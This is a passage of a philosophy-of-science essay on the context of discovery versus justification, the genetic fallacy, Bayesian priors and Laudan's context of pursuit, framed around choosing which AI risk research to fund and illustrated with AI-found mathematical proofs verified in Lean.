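# Discovery, justification and pursuit: whether an idea's origin bears on which AI risk research to fund

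## What is the difference between how an idea arose and what justifies it?

Philosophers of science distinguish how someone came to have an idea from whether the idea deserves belief. Since 1938 they have called the actual process of conceiving and developing an idea the context of discovery, and the assessment of whether evidence and argument support it the context of justification. The usual view is that an idea's origin does not bear on its truth. Origin here means the idea's whole causal history, including who proposed it, from what tradition and motives, and with whose money. Whether origin may bear on which ideas receive scarce effort and funds is a separate question. It has practical importance in AI risk research (research meant to understand or reduce serious harm from AI systems, including loss of human control over them), where funders have to choose among ideas that are often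 still untested.

The standard example is August Kekulé's proposal in 1865 that the six carbon atoms in a benzene molecule form a closed ring. In a speech twenty-five years later, he said that the idea had come to him while he dozed by the fire and saw a snake seize its own tail. Aufrecht (2010), in *Values in Science*, a dissertation on how philosophers have used the two contexts, notes that events look more complicated than Kekulé made them, and that he had probably met the idea before.

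Even so, suppose the dream happened just as he told it. Benzene also has six hydrogen atoms, and in a symmetrical ring all six positions are alike, so replacing any one of them with a chlorine atom should always give the same compound. Chemists do find only one such compound. This counts in favour of the ring whether Kekulé got the idea from a dream or from another chemist's book. If he got it from the book, the other chemist would deserve the credit, but the evidence for the ring would be the same. Rejecting the ring because Kekulé dreamed it would be an example of what philosophers call the genetic fallacy, judging a claim true or false from its origin when the origin is no evidence either way.

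### Reichenbach's two contexts

The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach introduced the terms "context of discovery" and "context of justification" in the opening pages of *Experience and Prediction* (1938), a book mainly devoted to defending induction, the inference from observed cases to general laws. He first sets aside facts that have no connection with the content of knowledge, such as that many astronomers are musical or come from the middle class, and leaves them to sociology. He keeps the fact that astronomers build telescopes to watch the stars, because it has to do with the content of astronomy.

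Reichenbach then separates epistemology, the theory of knowledge, from psychology. Actual thinking wanders and skips steps, so no theory of knowledge can be logically complete and also follow what goes on in a scientist's head. He therefore says philosophers should study a substitute, the "rational reconstruction", a term he borrows from Rudolf Carnap. It keeps the start and end of a train of thought and connects them with steps that logic can justify. The reconstruction must still correspond to what the scientist was thinking. Reichenbach remarks that people who see their own reasoning laid out this way feel that they understand it for the first time.

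Reichenbach explains rational reconstruction by pointing to the familiar difference between how a mathematician finds a theorem and how she presents it to the public. He calls the first the "context of discovery" and the second the "context of justification". *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts* (Aufrecht, 2018) gives the example of Einstein, who needed seven years to get from his first doubts about gravity to the general theory of relativity because he found it hard to free himself from older notions of space and time. A rational reconstruction would set out the evidence for the theory and could leave out the seven years.

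Reichenbach gives philosophy three tasks, and the reconstruction belongs to the one he calls descriptive. In the critical task, the philosopher judges whether the reconstructed reasoning is valid and reliable. In the advisory task, the philosopher may recommend a choice that no evidence can settle, such as which system of measurement to use, but cannot demand agreement. Aufrecht reads Reichenbach as drawing his line only between psychology and the descriptive task. A faithful reconstruction has to keep the scientist's logical mistakes, so that the critical task can expose them afterwards. On this reading, the philosopher only reconstructs an argument in the context of justification, and judges it later, in the critical task.

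Not everyone reads Reichenbach this way. Howard, in *Lost Wanderers in the Forest of Knowledge*, places the critical task inside the context of justification as well. Reichenbach wrote loosely enough to allow either reading, but Aufrecht makes a good textual point that the terms "context of discovery" and "context of justification" disappear from the book as soon as the critical task begins and return only some three hundred pages later.

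In the simpler, harsher version that later became standard, discovery is the generation of a new idea, an intuitive leap that follows no rules and that only psychologists, sociologists and historians can study. Justification is the testing of the idea against proper standards, and it belongs to philosophers. In 1938, Reichenbach would have disagreed with much of this. He gave philosophy a descriptive job, and he did not yet think that discovery followed no rules. Schiemann, in *Inductive Justification and Discovery*, quotes him as saying in the same book that scientists' way of making discoveries agrees to a surprising degree with the rules of induction. Reichenbach took the harsher view later. Arabatzis (2006), in *On the inextricability of the context of discovery*, cites a 1951 passage in which he denies that any logical rules could be used to build a "discovery machine" to do the work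 of genius.

Reichenbach's reason for wanting the distinction helps to explain its looseness. Nyrup (2017), in *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning*, traces it to a 1934 conference in Prague, where Reichenbach defended induction against several colleagues, including Otto Neurath, a far-left economist and sociologist. Neurath held that more than one theory is always compatible with logic and experience, that scientists choose among these theories partly by their social and political ends, and that they should admit this and debate those ends openly. Reichenbach replied in a short note in 1935. He granted that coming up with a theory is no more open to rules than guessing riddles, but held that researchers do follow rules when they defend a theory in public. According to Howard, answering Neurath was still the hidden purpose of the distinction in 1938, since a philosopher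 who considers only the context of justification never has to discuss political values in science.

Nyrup shows that the distinction changed when it was used this way. In 1935 it separated two activities of scientists. By 1938 Reichenbach was using it against the philosopher Ernest Nagel, who had objected that eminent physicists accept theories partly on aesthetic grounds. Reichenbach replied that such grounds belong to the psychology of discovery. By then, the context of justification had come to mean whatever part of science a philosopher can justify. This is a little too convenient, because a philosopher can assign to discovery any reason that scientists really give but that does not fit the philosopher's account. Still, anyone who accepts the distinction can correctly reply that its polemical origin is no argument against it.

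### When the method of finding was also the proof

Some of the founders of modern science would have resisted separating how an idea arose from what justifies it. Francis Bacon, in the *Novum Organum* of 1620, told the investigator to collect observations in tables, evaluate the tables, and refine the first results with further experiments until he arrived at the general properties of matter behind them. Newton wanted to derive propositions from the phenomena, and thought propositions reached this way were more secure than those supported by checking their consequences. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* describes such methods as having "probative force", meaning that the procedure that leads to a claim also supports it, so someone who holds this view would first ask how a claim was reached.

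Christiaan Huygens, Newton's contemporary, took the other approach of stating a claim, working out what should follow from it, and comparing that with observations. The claim's source doesn't matter under this approach, because a guess and a careful derivation are tested in the same way.

The philosopher Larry Laudan called the two camps generators and consequentialists, and Aufrecht's dissertation summarises his explanation of why the consequentialists won. One reason was the kind of theory scientists were trying to establish. One can imagine a mechanical rule that leads from observations of many heated gases to the law that all gases expand when heated. It is much harder to imagine one that leads to a complicated theory about things nobody can see, so testing such a theory after someone has proposed it looks more promising. The other reason was that an objection to the consequentialists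 weakened. A successful prediction never proves a theory, because some rival that nobody has thought of might predict the same thing. This was a strong objection while the generators hoped for certainty, but it lost most of its force once it became clear that their own methods were fallible too.

The current entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that later research found no such sharp contrast, since people tested claims by their consequences throughout the eighteenth century and the early methods were more pragmatic than Laudan's generation supposed. Newton claimed only "moral certainty", which falls short of proof. So the view that a claim's source is irrelevant to its merit spread gradually, and there was probably no moment when one camp defeated the other.

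In 1840, the English polymath William Whewell divided discovery into three elements. The first is a "happy thought", whose origin nobody can trace and which no rule can produce, although luck favours the prepared. He compared the lucky observation to a spark that fires a gun already loaded and aimed. The second is what he called colligation, the binding together of known facts under a new conception. The scientist does this slowly, going back and forth between making the measurements more exact and making the idea clearer, using each to improve the other. The third is verification, in which the idea has to account for the known facts, predict new ones, and preferably also explain facts of a kind it was not designed for.

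Twentieth-century philosophers adopted Whewell's view that no method can prescribe happy thoughts. They paid less attention to colligation and disagreed about whether it counts as discovery. Yet this is the stage at which someone spends months or years working on an idea without knowing whether it is right.

### Several distinctions under one name

By the 1980s philosophers were using Reichenbach's two terms for so many purposes that Paul Hoyningen-Huene tried to sort them out in a 1987 paper, which Aufrecht calls the most authoritative on the subject. The paper lists seven versions of the distinction. Some are fairly technical, such as the contrast between empirical and logical factors. Three of the seven cause most of the problems.

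At any stage in an idea's development, one can ask how good the case for it is so far. One version of the distinction instead has scientists discover first and justify later, which does not describe much real research, because people test and drop ideas throughout. Schiemann, in *Criticizing a Difference of Contexts*, adds that the older philosophical contrast behind Reichenbach's terms, between the genesis of knowledge and its validity, was never about sequence.

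Another version of the distinction divides the work among university departments, so that history, psychology and sociology study discovery and philosophy studies justification. This version has provoked the most resentment, perhaps because it is the one that affects careers and curricula.

The remaining version separates two kinds of question. Take Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume. We can ask what personal and political influences led Robert Boyle to trust experiments, or we can ask whether the law is justified. Even a complete answer to one question does not answer the other, no matter who asks or when. Hoyningen-Huene returned to the subject in 2006 in *Context of discovery versus context of justification and Thomas Kuhn*. He proposed keeping only this distinction between describing what happened and evaluating a claim by standards of knowledge, which he thought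 nobody had ever attacked.

Aufrecht doubts that he had found the core of every version, since Reichenbach's own context of justification mixes description with evaluation. She may well be right about Reichenbach, but that barely weakens the proposal, which can be useful even if it isn't what Reichenbach meant.

The versions are independent of each other. A historian can ask whether Boyle's law holds, and a philosopher can study Boyle's politics, without confusing the law's origin with its justification. An argument against one version may therefore not count against the others, which much of the dispute since the 1960s has overlooked.

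### What the critics showed

The most famous challenge to the distinction came in 1962 from Kuhn, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. He said that he had been brought up on the distinction and had long taken it to be about the nature of knowledge, but had great difficulty applying it to the ways scientists actually gain and accept knowledge. Philosophers had treated it as elementary logic, to be settled before looking at any science. Kuhn thought it was already part of "a traditional set of substantive answers" to the very questions it was supposed to help answer. His objection is more careful than its reputation suggests, because he says this does not make the distinction false. It does make the distinction part of a theory, he says, so it has to be tested against the facts, which in this case come from the history of science.

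Kuhn supports this complaint in the rest of his book. Scientists in a settled field share what he calls a paradigm, a past achievement that serves as a model for further work and sets standards for it. If a community's standards for judging evidence come from its paradigm, and the paradigm is a product of history, then one cannot judge a theory as the community does without knowing some of that history. When paradigms compete, scientists also have to rely on values such as simplicity and coherence, and no rule fixes how much each should count.

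This counts against the division by departments, and even more against the idea that justification is a matter of logic alone, but how an idea arose is still a different question from what justifies it. Hoyningen-Huene concludes that Kuhn attacked the contrast between empirical and logical factors but not the contrast between description and evaluation. Aufrecht agrees in substance. In her reading, Kuhn still separates a scientist's private thought processes from the justification of a theory. For Kuhn, as for Reichenbach, dreaming of a snake is not a reason to believe that benzene is a ring.

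Theodore Arabatzis argues from the meaning of the word "discovery" that the contexts of discovery and justification are inextricable. Saying that someone discovered the electron implies that electrons exist. Nobody speaks of the discovery of phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists wrongly believed burning things gave off. If "discovery" implies success, then reasons for believing in the thing are part of what makes it a discovery. Arabatzis supports this with the work that led to the electron and to the Zeeman effect, the splitting of spectral lines by a magnet. In both cases, investigators checked their results as they went and used what each check showed to work out the next step.

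The cases are convincing, and they refute the version of the distinction that places discovery and justification at separate times. They prove much less against the version that treats the two as separate questions. Aufrecht points out that Arabatzis shifts from the generation of an idea to the whole course of a successful investigation, and Arabatzis himself concedes that one can still distinguish how a hypothesis originally arose from the final form of its justification.

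Friedrich Steinle's study of Charles Dufay presents a harder case. Dufay arrived at the notion of two electricities in the eighteenth century by systematically varying his experiments, and he had to make new concepts to describe what he saw. Steinle argues that one can separate a claim's validity from its genesis only while everybody takes its concepts for granted; when the concepts are in dispute, their history becomes relevant again. This seems right about what one needs to know to evaluate such a claim. To judge whether "two electricities" was a good way of sorting the phenomena, one may have to know which phenomena Dufay was sorting and what he had tried before. But one still has to evaluate the claim, using that history as material.

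Siegel (1980) defended the distinction in *Justification, Discovery and the Naturalizing of Epistemology*, sorting earlier criticisms into two groups. Some critics attacked Reichenbach directly. Others attacked the separation of psychology from epistemology and wanted to "naturalize" the theory of knowledge, that is, to make it part of the empirical study of how people come to believe things. Siegel held that both attacks fail, and that without the distinction we cannot properly understand how scientific claims purport to portray the world.

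In his favor, a psychologist who reports that most people misjudge odds has already used a standard of correct odds, which she did not get by surveying people. Facts about how scientists reason can show that a philosopher's standards are unrealistic or impossible to follow, but they cannot by themselves show that scientists reason well. However, this kind of reply again defends only the difference between two questions. It does not support a timetable for research or give philosophers an exclusive claim to one of the questions.

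### Ideas that nobody has tested yet

Even the version of the distinction that survives leaves out the stage between having an idea and accepting it. Accepting an idea means treating it as if it were true because the evidence warrants this. Most scientific work happens before that point, and somebody has to decide whether the work is worthwhile. Knowing how the idea arose does not settle this, and neither does knowing whether it is justified, since a new idea is nearly always not yet justified.

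Reichenbach noticed such cases and dealt with them in two ways, neither satisfactory. Sometimes he treated the reasons for taking up an idea as evidence for it. He wrote that Einstein's theory of gravitation was a great discovery even before astronomers confirmed it, because the facts already known pointed to it. At other times he treated the reasons as a matter of psychology. In a 1944 book on quantum mechanics, he allowed that the analogies Erwin Schrödinger used in developing his theory could be an excellent guide for discovery, but declined to analyse them, saying that his book was about logic.

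N. R. Hanson objected to this neglect in 1958. He said scientists' reasons for suggesting a hypothesis differ in type from their reasons for accepting it. They might suggest one because it resembles something that worked elsewhere or has a certain symmetry. Hanson presented this as a logic of discovery, which confused his readers, because he was discussing what makes a hypothesis worth investigating once somebody has thought of it and said little about how anyone comes to think of one. Wesley Salmon replied in 1967 that we use such reasons to judge how probable a hypothesis is before we test it, so they belong with justification.

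Nyrup argues that Hanson and Salmon both kept Reichenbach's assumption that a reason for working on an idea is just a weak reason for believing it. Laudan later treated work on an idea as a separate stage, the context of pursuit, in which people develop, apply or test the idea without committing to its truth. Reichenbach's assumption looks doubtful. Suppose a chemist in the 1860s has six proposed structures for benzene and the means to test only one. She can find out where each came from and weigh what little evidence there is for it, but to choose which to test, she also needs to know what each experiment would cost and how much she would learn from the result.

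## Can an idea's origin tell us whether it is true?

Logic teachers usually warn against judging whether an idea is true by where it came from. A chemist choosing among six structures for benzene would be doing this if she used their origins to decide which is most likely to be right. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, dates the term "genetic fallacy" to the 1920s or 1930s and says it first described the mistake, in scientific method, of confusing a theory's logical structure with its history. He cites Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel's 1934 logic textbook for this sense, and APA Blog's *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (2021) credits the two men with coining the term. Nagel is also the philosopher Reichenbach was answering in 1938. Ward (2010), in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, still describes the fallacy in the traditional way, as confusing the context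 of discovery with the context of justification.

The term's meaning has widened since then, and textbooks disagree about it. Some say that judging a belief by its origin is always a fallacy, while others say this only of rejecting one for its origin. Klement notes that one author defines the fallacy as condemning an idea for its source, but explains it by saying that origins are irrelevant to an idea's merit, which would also rule out praising an idea for its source. A reference chapter titled *Genetic Fallacy* (2018) applies the term more narrowly, to conclusions that rest solely on origin. All these definitions leave open whether an origin is ever evidence, and if it sometimes is, using it in those cases is not a fallacy.

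The tobacco industry's argument against smoking bans is a clear case of the fallacy. Researchers in Nazi Germany discovered that smoking harms bystanders, and the German word for passive smoking dates from that time. When Western countries considered bans much later, the industry reminded people of this history. The argument is worthless, as APA Blog explains, because we have overwhelming independent evidence of the harm. But if these researchers' reports were our only evidence, it would be sensible to ask who they were and whether they wanted a certain answer.

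A belief's origin can be evidence that it is true, if beliefs with that sort of origin tend to be true. The usual argument that origins are irrelevant begins with the fact that a belief's truth depends only on its content. Whether the cat is on the mat doesn't depend on who believes it or why. But evidence for a belief doesn't have to be what makes it true. Paw prints on the mat are evidence that the cat was there, even though they don't make it true.

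### Good sources and bad ones

Klement describes several kinds of argument from origin that are not fallacious. In the simplest, the fact itself caused the belief, so the belief must be true. As he admits, this comes close to begging the question, because to know that the cat on the mat caused someone's belief, we must already know that the cat is on the mat. In a more useful kind, the belief came from a process that produces true beliefs much more often than false ones, so it is probably true. For example, someone with good eyesight who looks at a cat from two metres away in daylight is usually right about where it is.

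It is harder to infer from an idea's bad origin that the idea is false. Klement's example is a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions. Its answers are worthless as evidence, but half of them are right. To infer that a belief is false, we would need a source that is wrong more often than chance. Few sources are, though a teenager determined to disagree with his parents about everything might be one. Similarly, suppose a politician chose her position on gun control because she read in a study that she could not win otherwise. Her motive is no reason to think the position is wrong. If she had instead lost campaign money by taking it, we might admire her, but that would be no reason to think the position is right.

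The eight-ball is a slightly misleading model for scientific theories, though, because it chooses between only two answers. A detailed theory is one of a huge number of possible theories, nearly all of them false. If its author picked it haphazardly, it is almost certainly false too. The bad source leaves the theory at the very low probability that any arbitrary theory has, but doesn't lower it further. Klement allows for something like this when he lists, among his exceptions, an astrologer's very detailed prediction about someone's life.

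Most of what we believe comes from other people's word, as Ballantyne (2015) remarks in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, so questions about sources come up constantly. Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* separates testimony from argument. If a liar tells us what he saw, we have good reason to doubt him. If he gives us an argument, we can check the steps ourselves, and his character doesn't affect whether they are sound. A scientific paper contains both testimony and argument. Readers can check the reasoning, but they usually have to take the author's word that she ran the experiments as described and did not leave out the ones that failed. Who she is and who paid her can therefore matter when we judge her account of the experiments, even when they are irrelevant to her reasoning.

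### Salmon on the source of a hypothesis

Wesley Salmon, who in 1967 had treated reasons for suggesting a hypothesis as part of its justification, gave origin a definite place in the assessment of scientific ideas. He used Bayes's theorem, a rule for revising the probability of a hypothesis when new evidence arrives. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, it can be written as

P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) ÷ P(E).

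P(H) is the prior probability, the probability of H before we consider the new evidence. P(E given H) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing this evidence if H is true. In *Rationality and Objectivity in Science*, Salmon illustrates the theorem with an imaginary factory that makes 6,000 can openers a day. A new machine makes 5,000 of them, of which 1% are defective, and an old machine makes 1,000, of which 3% are defective. The prior probability that a randomly chosen opener came from the new machine is 5/6. If the opener turns out to be defective, the probability falls to 5/8, because the new machine makes 50 of the day's 80 defective openers.

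The prior in this case comes from the factory's records. For a scientific hypothesis, Salmon thought, the prior should be our best estimate of how often hypotheses of that kind succeed. He based the estimate on three sorts of criteria. Formal criteria concern whether the hypothesis is consistent with itself and with accepted theories. Material criteria concern its content, such as how simple it is or whether it resembles something already established. Pragmatic criteria concern the circumstances in which it originated. The philosopher Abner Shimony had observed that hypotheses seriously put forward by serious scientists have some real chance of success, and Salmon added that hypotheses from cranks have almost none. He recalled a psychologist friend who said, when *Dianetics* came out, that he could not condemn the book before reading it but would do so afterwards. Its author, L. Ron Hubbard,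 was an engineer with no training in psychology.

Salmon allowed only some features of the source to count. He worried that a scientist might give a hypothesis a low prior because of a hangover, a disagreement with the proposer's politics, or prejudice against the proposer's ethnic group. The mathematics of probability permits this, since a person's probabilities can be consistent with each other and still be silly. So he also required the prior to reflect experience of what actually succeeds, which rules out the proposer's ethnicity but may allow their training.

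The requirement is right but can be hard to apply, because every hypothesis belongs to many kinds at once. Salmon's own history of the electric current is a good example. Alessandro Volta invented the battery in 1800, but Hans Christian Oersted did not discover that a current moves a magnetic needle until 1820. Salmon says that others apparently did not try the experiment because of their Cartesian view of nature, and that Oersted tried it because he was drawn to *Naturphilosophie*, a speculative German philosophy of nature. Someone who classed his idea with the other products of that philosophy might have given it a very low prior, while someone who classed it with the ideas of trained physicists would have given it a higher one. Neither would have been crudely prejudiced, and it is not obvious which of them would have followed experience more closely.

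In *The Appraisal of Theories* (1990), Salmon applies this to Reichenbach's distinction between discovery and justification. When he first read Kuhn, he thought Kuhn was rejecting the distinction and was so shocked that he stopped reading. He later agreed with Kuhn that scientists cannot choose between theories without judging how plausible they are beforehand. But he denied that this breaks down the distinction, because Bayes's theorem gives prior plausibility a place within justification. If he is right, facts about how an idea arose can also belong there, and are sometimes evidence about whether the idea is justified.

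### Debunking arguments

People also use a belief's origin to weaken the case for it. Philosophers call this a debunking argument. It is the best-known kind of genealogical argument, which draws a conclusion about an idea from how people came to hold it. One common debunking argument is that natural selection would have given us roughly the moral feelings we have whether or not there are any moral truths, because those feelings helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Its conclusion is that our having these feelings is no evidence that they are correct.

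A debunker has to show that the cause of a belief would have produced it just as easily if the belief were false. Showing that the belief has a cause is not enough, since every belief has one. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of someone who thinks Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory both explains the belief and is a good reason for it.

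According to Klement, such arguments work best against a common kind of reasoning, in which we believe something because its truth would best explain why people believe it. For example, if I am sure that the 2004 Olympics will be in Athens but cannot remember how I learned it, I may reassure myself that I must have read it somewhere reliable. Many defences of moral intuitions have a similar form: people in different places agree on many moral questions, and the best explanation might be that they have all grasped the same moral truths. A critic can reply with a better explanation of the agreement, such as shared evolution or upbringing. This reply is fair, even though it may sound like a textbook genetic fallacy, because the defender's argument already relied on the belief's origin. If the reply succeeds, it defeats the argument, but the belief may still be true or have other support.

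Srinivasan (2019), in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, calls the worry that our beliefs and concepts will look doubtful once we learn where they came from "genealogical anxiety". She finds it as far back as the early Greek critics of traditional religion. Philosophers who defend debunkers often say that a discreditable history removes a belief's justification, but she argues that this strategy is less promising than it first seems. One difficulty is that a debunker's own beliefs also have a history that could easily have gone differently. If that were enough to undermine a belief, it would also undermine the premises of the debunking argument.

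### When the source stops mattering

The can openers also illustrate how an origin can lose its relevance. An opener from the old machine is three times as likely to be defective as one from the new machine, so a buyer who knows nothing else should prefer the new machine's openers. Once the buyer has tried an opener and it works, he no longer needs to know which machine made it. The test has screened off the machine. In general, one fact screens off another when, once we know the first, the second no longer changes the probability in question. For a hypothesis H, evidence E and origin O, this means

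P(H given E and O) = P(H given E).

The equation holds exactly for every origin only if the test is very good. Suppose the buyer's test never fails a working opener but misses one defective opener in ten. Then an opener that passes has about a 0.3% chance of being defective if it came from the old machine, and about 0.1% if it came from the new one. The machine still makes a difference, though a much smaller one than before the test.

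Evidence for scientific hypotheses is nearly always like the second test. Mathematics comes closest to the first, and in 2026 it provided some unusually clear cases, because the proofs came from sources that many people would have distrusted. One is the proof of a conjecture that the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had proposed almost two decades earlier. The conjecture is about polynomials, and it implies that on yes-or-no questions about random data, a quantum computer cannot get by with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. According to *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) found the proof with its own research system, which ran an Anthropic model that is not public. The system had a complete proof on the third day, and the proof then passed a check in Lean, a program that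 verifies every step of a formal proof.

In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he had not yet understood the proof but believed it, because Lean had certified it and human experts had gone through it and understood it. Neither reason depends on who found the proof. He did not know how much of the work the startup's system had done and how much the model had done, and he didn't need to know that to believe the proof.

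An earlier attempt on the same problem had a much more reassuring origin. In 2019 two mathematicians, Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein, announced a proof. When Aaronson wrote *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, he had not yet studied the proof carefully, but he thought its 19 pages looked clear and approachable and used the concepts he had expected a proof to need. The proof turned out to be wrong. Someone judging the two proofs by their origins alone would probably have trusted the wrong one.

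A certificate can show that a proof is correct even when the proof is badly written. OpenAI released 372 mathematical results in October 2026, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain puzzles. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent her career on the problem and found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without help from an AI. The proof came with a Lean certificate, but only some of the 372 results did. Until someone had worked through the others, readers could assess them by little except the record of the system that produced them and the judgment of the mathematicians who advised on the release.

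Even a certificate falls just short of strict screening off. Lean checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that this statement is the conjecture rather than a similar but easier claim. Until someone has done so, it matters whether the source is careful or prone to cutting corners. Afterwards, knowing the source adds almost nothing. In a related example, Klement finishes a long proof of a surprising theorem and reassures himself that he is usually right about such things. If someone then points out that he was under pressure to publish, he should be less sure, though he could ignore the pressure if he had a certificate.

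### How quickly the source's influence fades

Outside mathematics, more evidence usually makes an idea's origin less important but not irrelevant. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the same hypothesis could have come from either of two sources. Ideas from the first have turned out right 5% of the time and ideas from the second 20% of the time, so we use these figures as priors. We then measure the strength of any new evidence by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false.

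The calculation is easiest with odds. A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, and 20% is odds of 1 to 4. By Bayes's theorem, we multiply these odds by the likelihood ratio. With a ratio of 100, the 5% probability rises to 84% (odds of 100 to 19), and the 20% probability rises to 96% (odds of 100 to 4).

| Likelihood ratio of the evidence | Probability, first source | Probability, second source | Difference in percentage points |
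|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence) | 5% | 20% | 15 |
| 10 | 34% | 71% | 37 |
| 100 | 84% | 96% | 12 |
| 10,000 | 99.8% | 99.96% | 0.15 |

Philosophers call this the washing out of the priors. With a ratio of 10,000, the hypothesis's origin hardly matters for most purposes. But the evidence has not screened off the source. We multiply both odds by the same number, so however strong the evidence is, the odds for the second source remain 4.75 times as high as the odds for the first. The hypothesis from the first source is still almost five times as likely to be false, which could matter if a mistake would be disastrous.

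With a ratio of 10, the two probabilities are further apart than they were with no evidence. A little evidence makes a hypothesis from the second source likely to be true, but leaves one from the first source unlikely. So if two people disagree about how far to trust a source, the first encouraging results may increase their disagreement about the hypothesis, even if they agree completely about how strong that evidence is.

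Salmon points out that the priors wash out only if people agree on the likelihoods, and in practice they may not. Copernicus's theory implied that the stars should seem to shift slightly as the earth goes round the sun, and astronomers could see no shift. The theory could explain this if the stars were almost unimaginably far away, but nobody at the time had a good way to judge how probable that was. It is also hard to judge how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were false, since that covers every alternative nobody has thought of yet. In the later paper, Salmon avoids this problem by comparing only two named theories at a time. But if both explain the evidence equally well, the comparison depends entirely on the priors. He mentions the dispute over what killed the dinosaurs, in which one side had a plausible story about an asteroid or comet and the other had one about volcanoes.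 Until someone finds evidence that fits one story better, the choice between them still depends on whatever made one more plausible beforehand.

The example also assumes that evidence is worth the same whoever proposed the hypothesis and however they arrived at it. Many philosophers would disagree, holding that a theory gains more support from predicting a result than from accommodating one its author already knew. *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* lists Peirce, Duhem, Popper and Kuhn among the supporters of this view, and Mill and Keynes among its opponents. The view has some merit even in Bayesian terms. Anyone can build a theory to fit known results, so the fit tells us little about whether the author's methods are any good. A successful prediction is harder to produce with bad methods, so it gives us some reason to trust the rest of what the author proposes. If so,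 the order in which a theory and its evidence appeared, which is a fact about the theory's history, can affect how much we should believe the theory.

An idea's origin therefore has the most influence on belief when direct evidence is thin or does not favour one idea over another. This is usually the case when someone is deciding which idea to work on next, because the tests that would make the origin unimportant are part of the work still to be done. It is rarely the case when someone is deciding whether to accept a well-tested theory.

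## Why work on a theory one does not accept?

A new theory usually has little evidence behind it because nobody has yet done the work that would produce any. If scientists worked only on well-supported theories, the first theory in a field to gain some support would keep all the attention, and no later theory could gain enough support to compete. Philosophers call this the problem of innovation. Rachel and Larry Laudan (1989), in *Dominance and the disunity of method*, asked how it can be rational to use new theories when they nearly always fail the demanding standards for acceptance. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend had already complained that demanding a guarantee of success before allowing research on an idea is "putting the cart before the horse", since only the research could provide the guarantee.

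*Scientific Promise* (Fischer 2026), a survey of the debate, attributes to Reichenbach and his allies the view that scientists take up new theories on a hunch and that philosophers have nothing to add. But societies spend large sums on science because they believe that scientists decide rationally, and choosing what to work on is one of scientists' main decisions.

Another reply is that working on a theory takes less evidence than accepting it. This is true, but it gives nobody a reason to leave an established theory for a new one, because the established theory also meets the lower standard, and by a wider margin. As Fischer points out, we need a different standard, on which a poorly supported theory can do better than a well-supported one.

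### Laudan's answer

Larry Laudan proposed such a standard in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977). He thought that science aims to solve problems and could not aim at truth. As he later put it in *The Philosophy of Progress* (1981), we would not recognise a true theory if we had one and cannot even tell whether we are getting closer. But we can tell whether a theory solves a problem. In his account, a theory solves a problem if a description of the puzzling fact follows from the theory together with the circumstances of the case. Ptolemy's astronomy solved the problem of why planets sometimes appear to move backwards, even though it was false.

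Laudan counted two sorts of problems. Empirical problems are facts about the world that seem to need explaining. Conceptual problems are faults in the theory itself, such as an inconsistency, or conflicts between it and some other well-founded view. Koertge (1981) summarises the scoring in *In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality*, a critical commentary on Laudan's book: a theory gains credit for the empirical problems it solves and loses credit for the anomalies and conceptual problems it generates, with more important problems counting for more. Laudan mostly applied this to whole research programmes, which he called research traditions. These are sustained lines of work that share questions, assumptions and methods.

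Laudan solves the problem of innovation by using a programme's problem-solving score in two ways. Scientists should accept the programme that has solved the most so far. But they can always rationally pursue a programme that is solving problems faster than its rivals, even if its total is much lower. Pursuing it can mean improving the theory, as the early quantum physicists did, or applying it to something else, as chemists later did when they used quantum mechanics to study molecules. Neither requires believing the theory, so a scientist can work in two programmes that contradict each other. In *Why was the Logic of Discovery Abandoned?* (1980), Laudan therefore placed pursuit outside both discovery and justification.

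Laudan's main example is John Dalton's theory that every chemical element consists of atoms with a characteristic weight. In the early nineteenth century, when Dalton proposed it, most chemists explained reactions by elective affinities, the tendency of each substance to combine with some substances rather than others. That programme had a century of support and covered far more reactions than Dalton's theory, which also had serious problems. But Dalton's theory predicted that elements combine in fixed proportions by weight and in simple multiples of them. For example, a given weight of carbon takes up exactly twice as much oxygen in carbon dioxide as in carbon monoxide. Chemists could use such proportions to work out the relative weights of each element's atoms, and this soon gave them a great deal to do. In Laudan's terms, a chemist of the time could reasonably have accepted elective affinities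 while working on Dalton's theory.

Laudan admitted that this looks like having it both ways, and said that he designed the distinction to allow that. It lets him keep strict standards for acceptance without stopping anyone from developing new ideas. For instance, he thought it was irrational to accept Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift in the 1930s, although geologists now accept a rather similar theory. The later success does not show that geologists should have believed Wegener then, because what it is rational to accept depends on the evidence available at the time.

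### What a rate of progress measures

Suppose an old programme has solved 200 problems and solves 2 more each year, while a young rival has solved 20 and solves 8 more each year. Laudan would accept the old programme and pursue the young one. If both keep their pace, the young one catches up after 30 years, when each has solved 260. A scientist who worked only on the accepted programme might spend a whole career on the one about to lose its lead.

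A plausible reason to join a fast-moving field is that new questions tend to arise as quickly as old ones are answered, so a newcomer can hope to find some easy ones. In a field that has not moved for a long time, others have probably solved the easy questions already.

But the rate also depends on how many people work on each programme. Suppose 10 work on the old one and 80 on the young one.

| | Old programme | Young programme |
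|---|---|---|
| Problems solved so far | 200 | 20 |
| Problems solved per year | 2 | 8 |
| People working on it | 10 | 80 |
| Problems solved per person per year | 0.2 | 0.1 |

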